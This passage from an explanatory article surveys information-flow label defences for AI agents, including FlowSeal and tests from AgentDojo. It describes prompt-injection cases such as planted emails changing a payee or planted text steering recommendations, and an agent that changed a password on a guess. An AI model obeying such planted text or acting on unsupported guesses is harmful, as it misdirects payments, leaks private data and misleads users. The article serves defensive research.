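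The objection about memory is stronger. In the formal model behind Fides, labels stay with stored data, but a real harness has to save the labels with every note and restore them later, much as MemLineage keeps its records of influence. If an unlabelled note led to a payment, NeuroTaint could help the firm trace the payment afterwards but would not have stopped it.

### Rules that someone has to write

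Information-flow control needs a source of labels and policies. Costa and colleagues assume that the data already carries labels or that software can infer them. For instance, they infer an email's permitted readers from its addresses, although its recipients may have shared it more widely. Labelling mail from known suppliers as trusted would let the assistant pay genuine invoices, but it would also let someone who had taken over the caterer's account change the payee.

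Deciding when to relax a label is harder still. An agent may need to follow a supplier's written instructions or send a customer part of a confidential file, and fixed rules cannot cover every such case. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence against people who try to talk a personal assistant into revealing private information. FlowSeal labels records by owner, and software outside the model's context intercepts every attempt to write or share them. A language model still decides whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but it receives only the record and the message, so the person making the request cannot argue with it.

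In tests, FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the private items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other tools. Their design still relies on an uncertain judgment, but makes that judgment where an attacker has less influence.

### False answers that break no rule

Some attacks succeed without any forbidden action. In one AgentDojo test, planted text makes the agent recommend a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues do not count this as a successful injection, because the agent called no forbidden tool and revealed no secret. They note that the recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an application could show the label to the user or use it to block the answer. If the office assistant summarised reviews of caterers, a planted review could lead the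 employee to book a bad caterer herself.

An agent can also make bad decisions using trusted data. In another test, a user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent saw only the dates and amounts of payments, because their descriptions were untrusted and hidden from it. It judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password. The agent had guessed, but it broke no rule because its decision used only trusted data.

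Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that labels cannot solve this problem because information can cause an action without justifying it. For example, an agent may act on a false memory, which gives the action no support. A label shows where a claim came from, but someone still has to check whether the claim is true.

### Use in products

Most published evidence about these systems comes from benchmarks and prototypes. FlowSeal's trial was closer to everyday use than most because it used live Gmail and Notion accounts. In that trial, the leak rate was 34.7% with a prompt-based defence and zero with FlowSeal.

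Commercial agents mostly rely on people to confirm consequential actions instead of tracking information flow. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, name OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use tool and GitHub Copilot as examples. They say that such agents lack the information to tell when confirmation is unnecessary, and sometimes fail to ask when it is needed. Claude Code's auto mode also keeps untrusted text from its reviewer, but the reviewer is a language model that doesn't check labels.

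Labels could also improve the prompts that people already see. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying where the data in a request came from. The office owner would then see, next to a proposed account number, that it came from a stranger's email. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.
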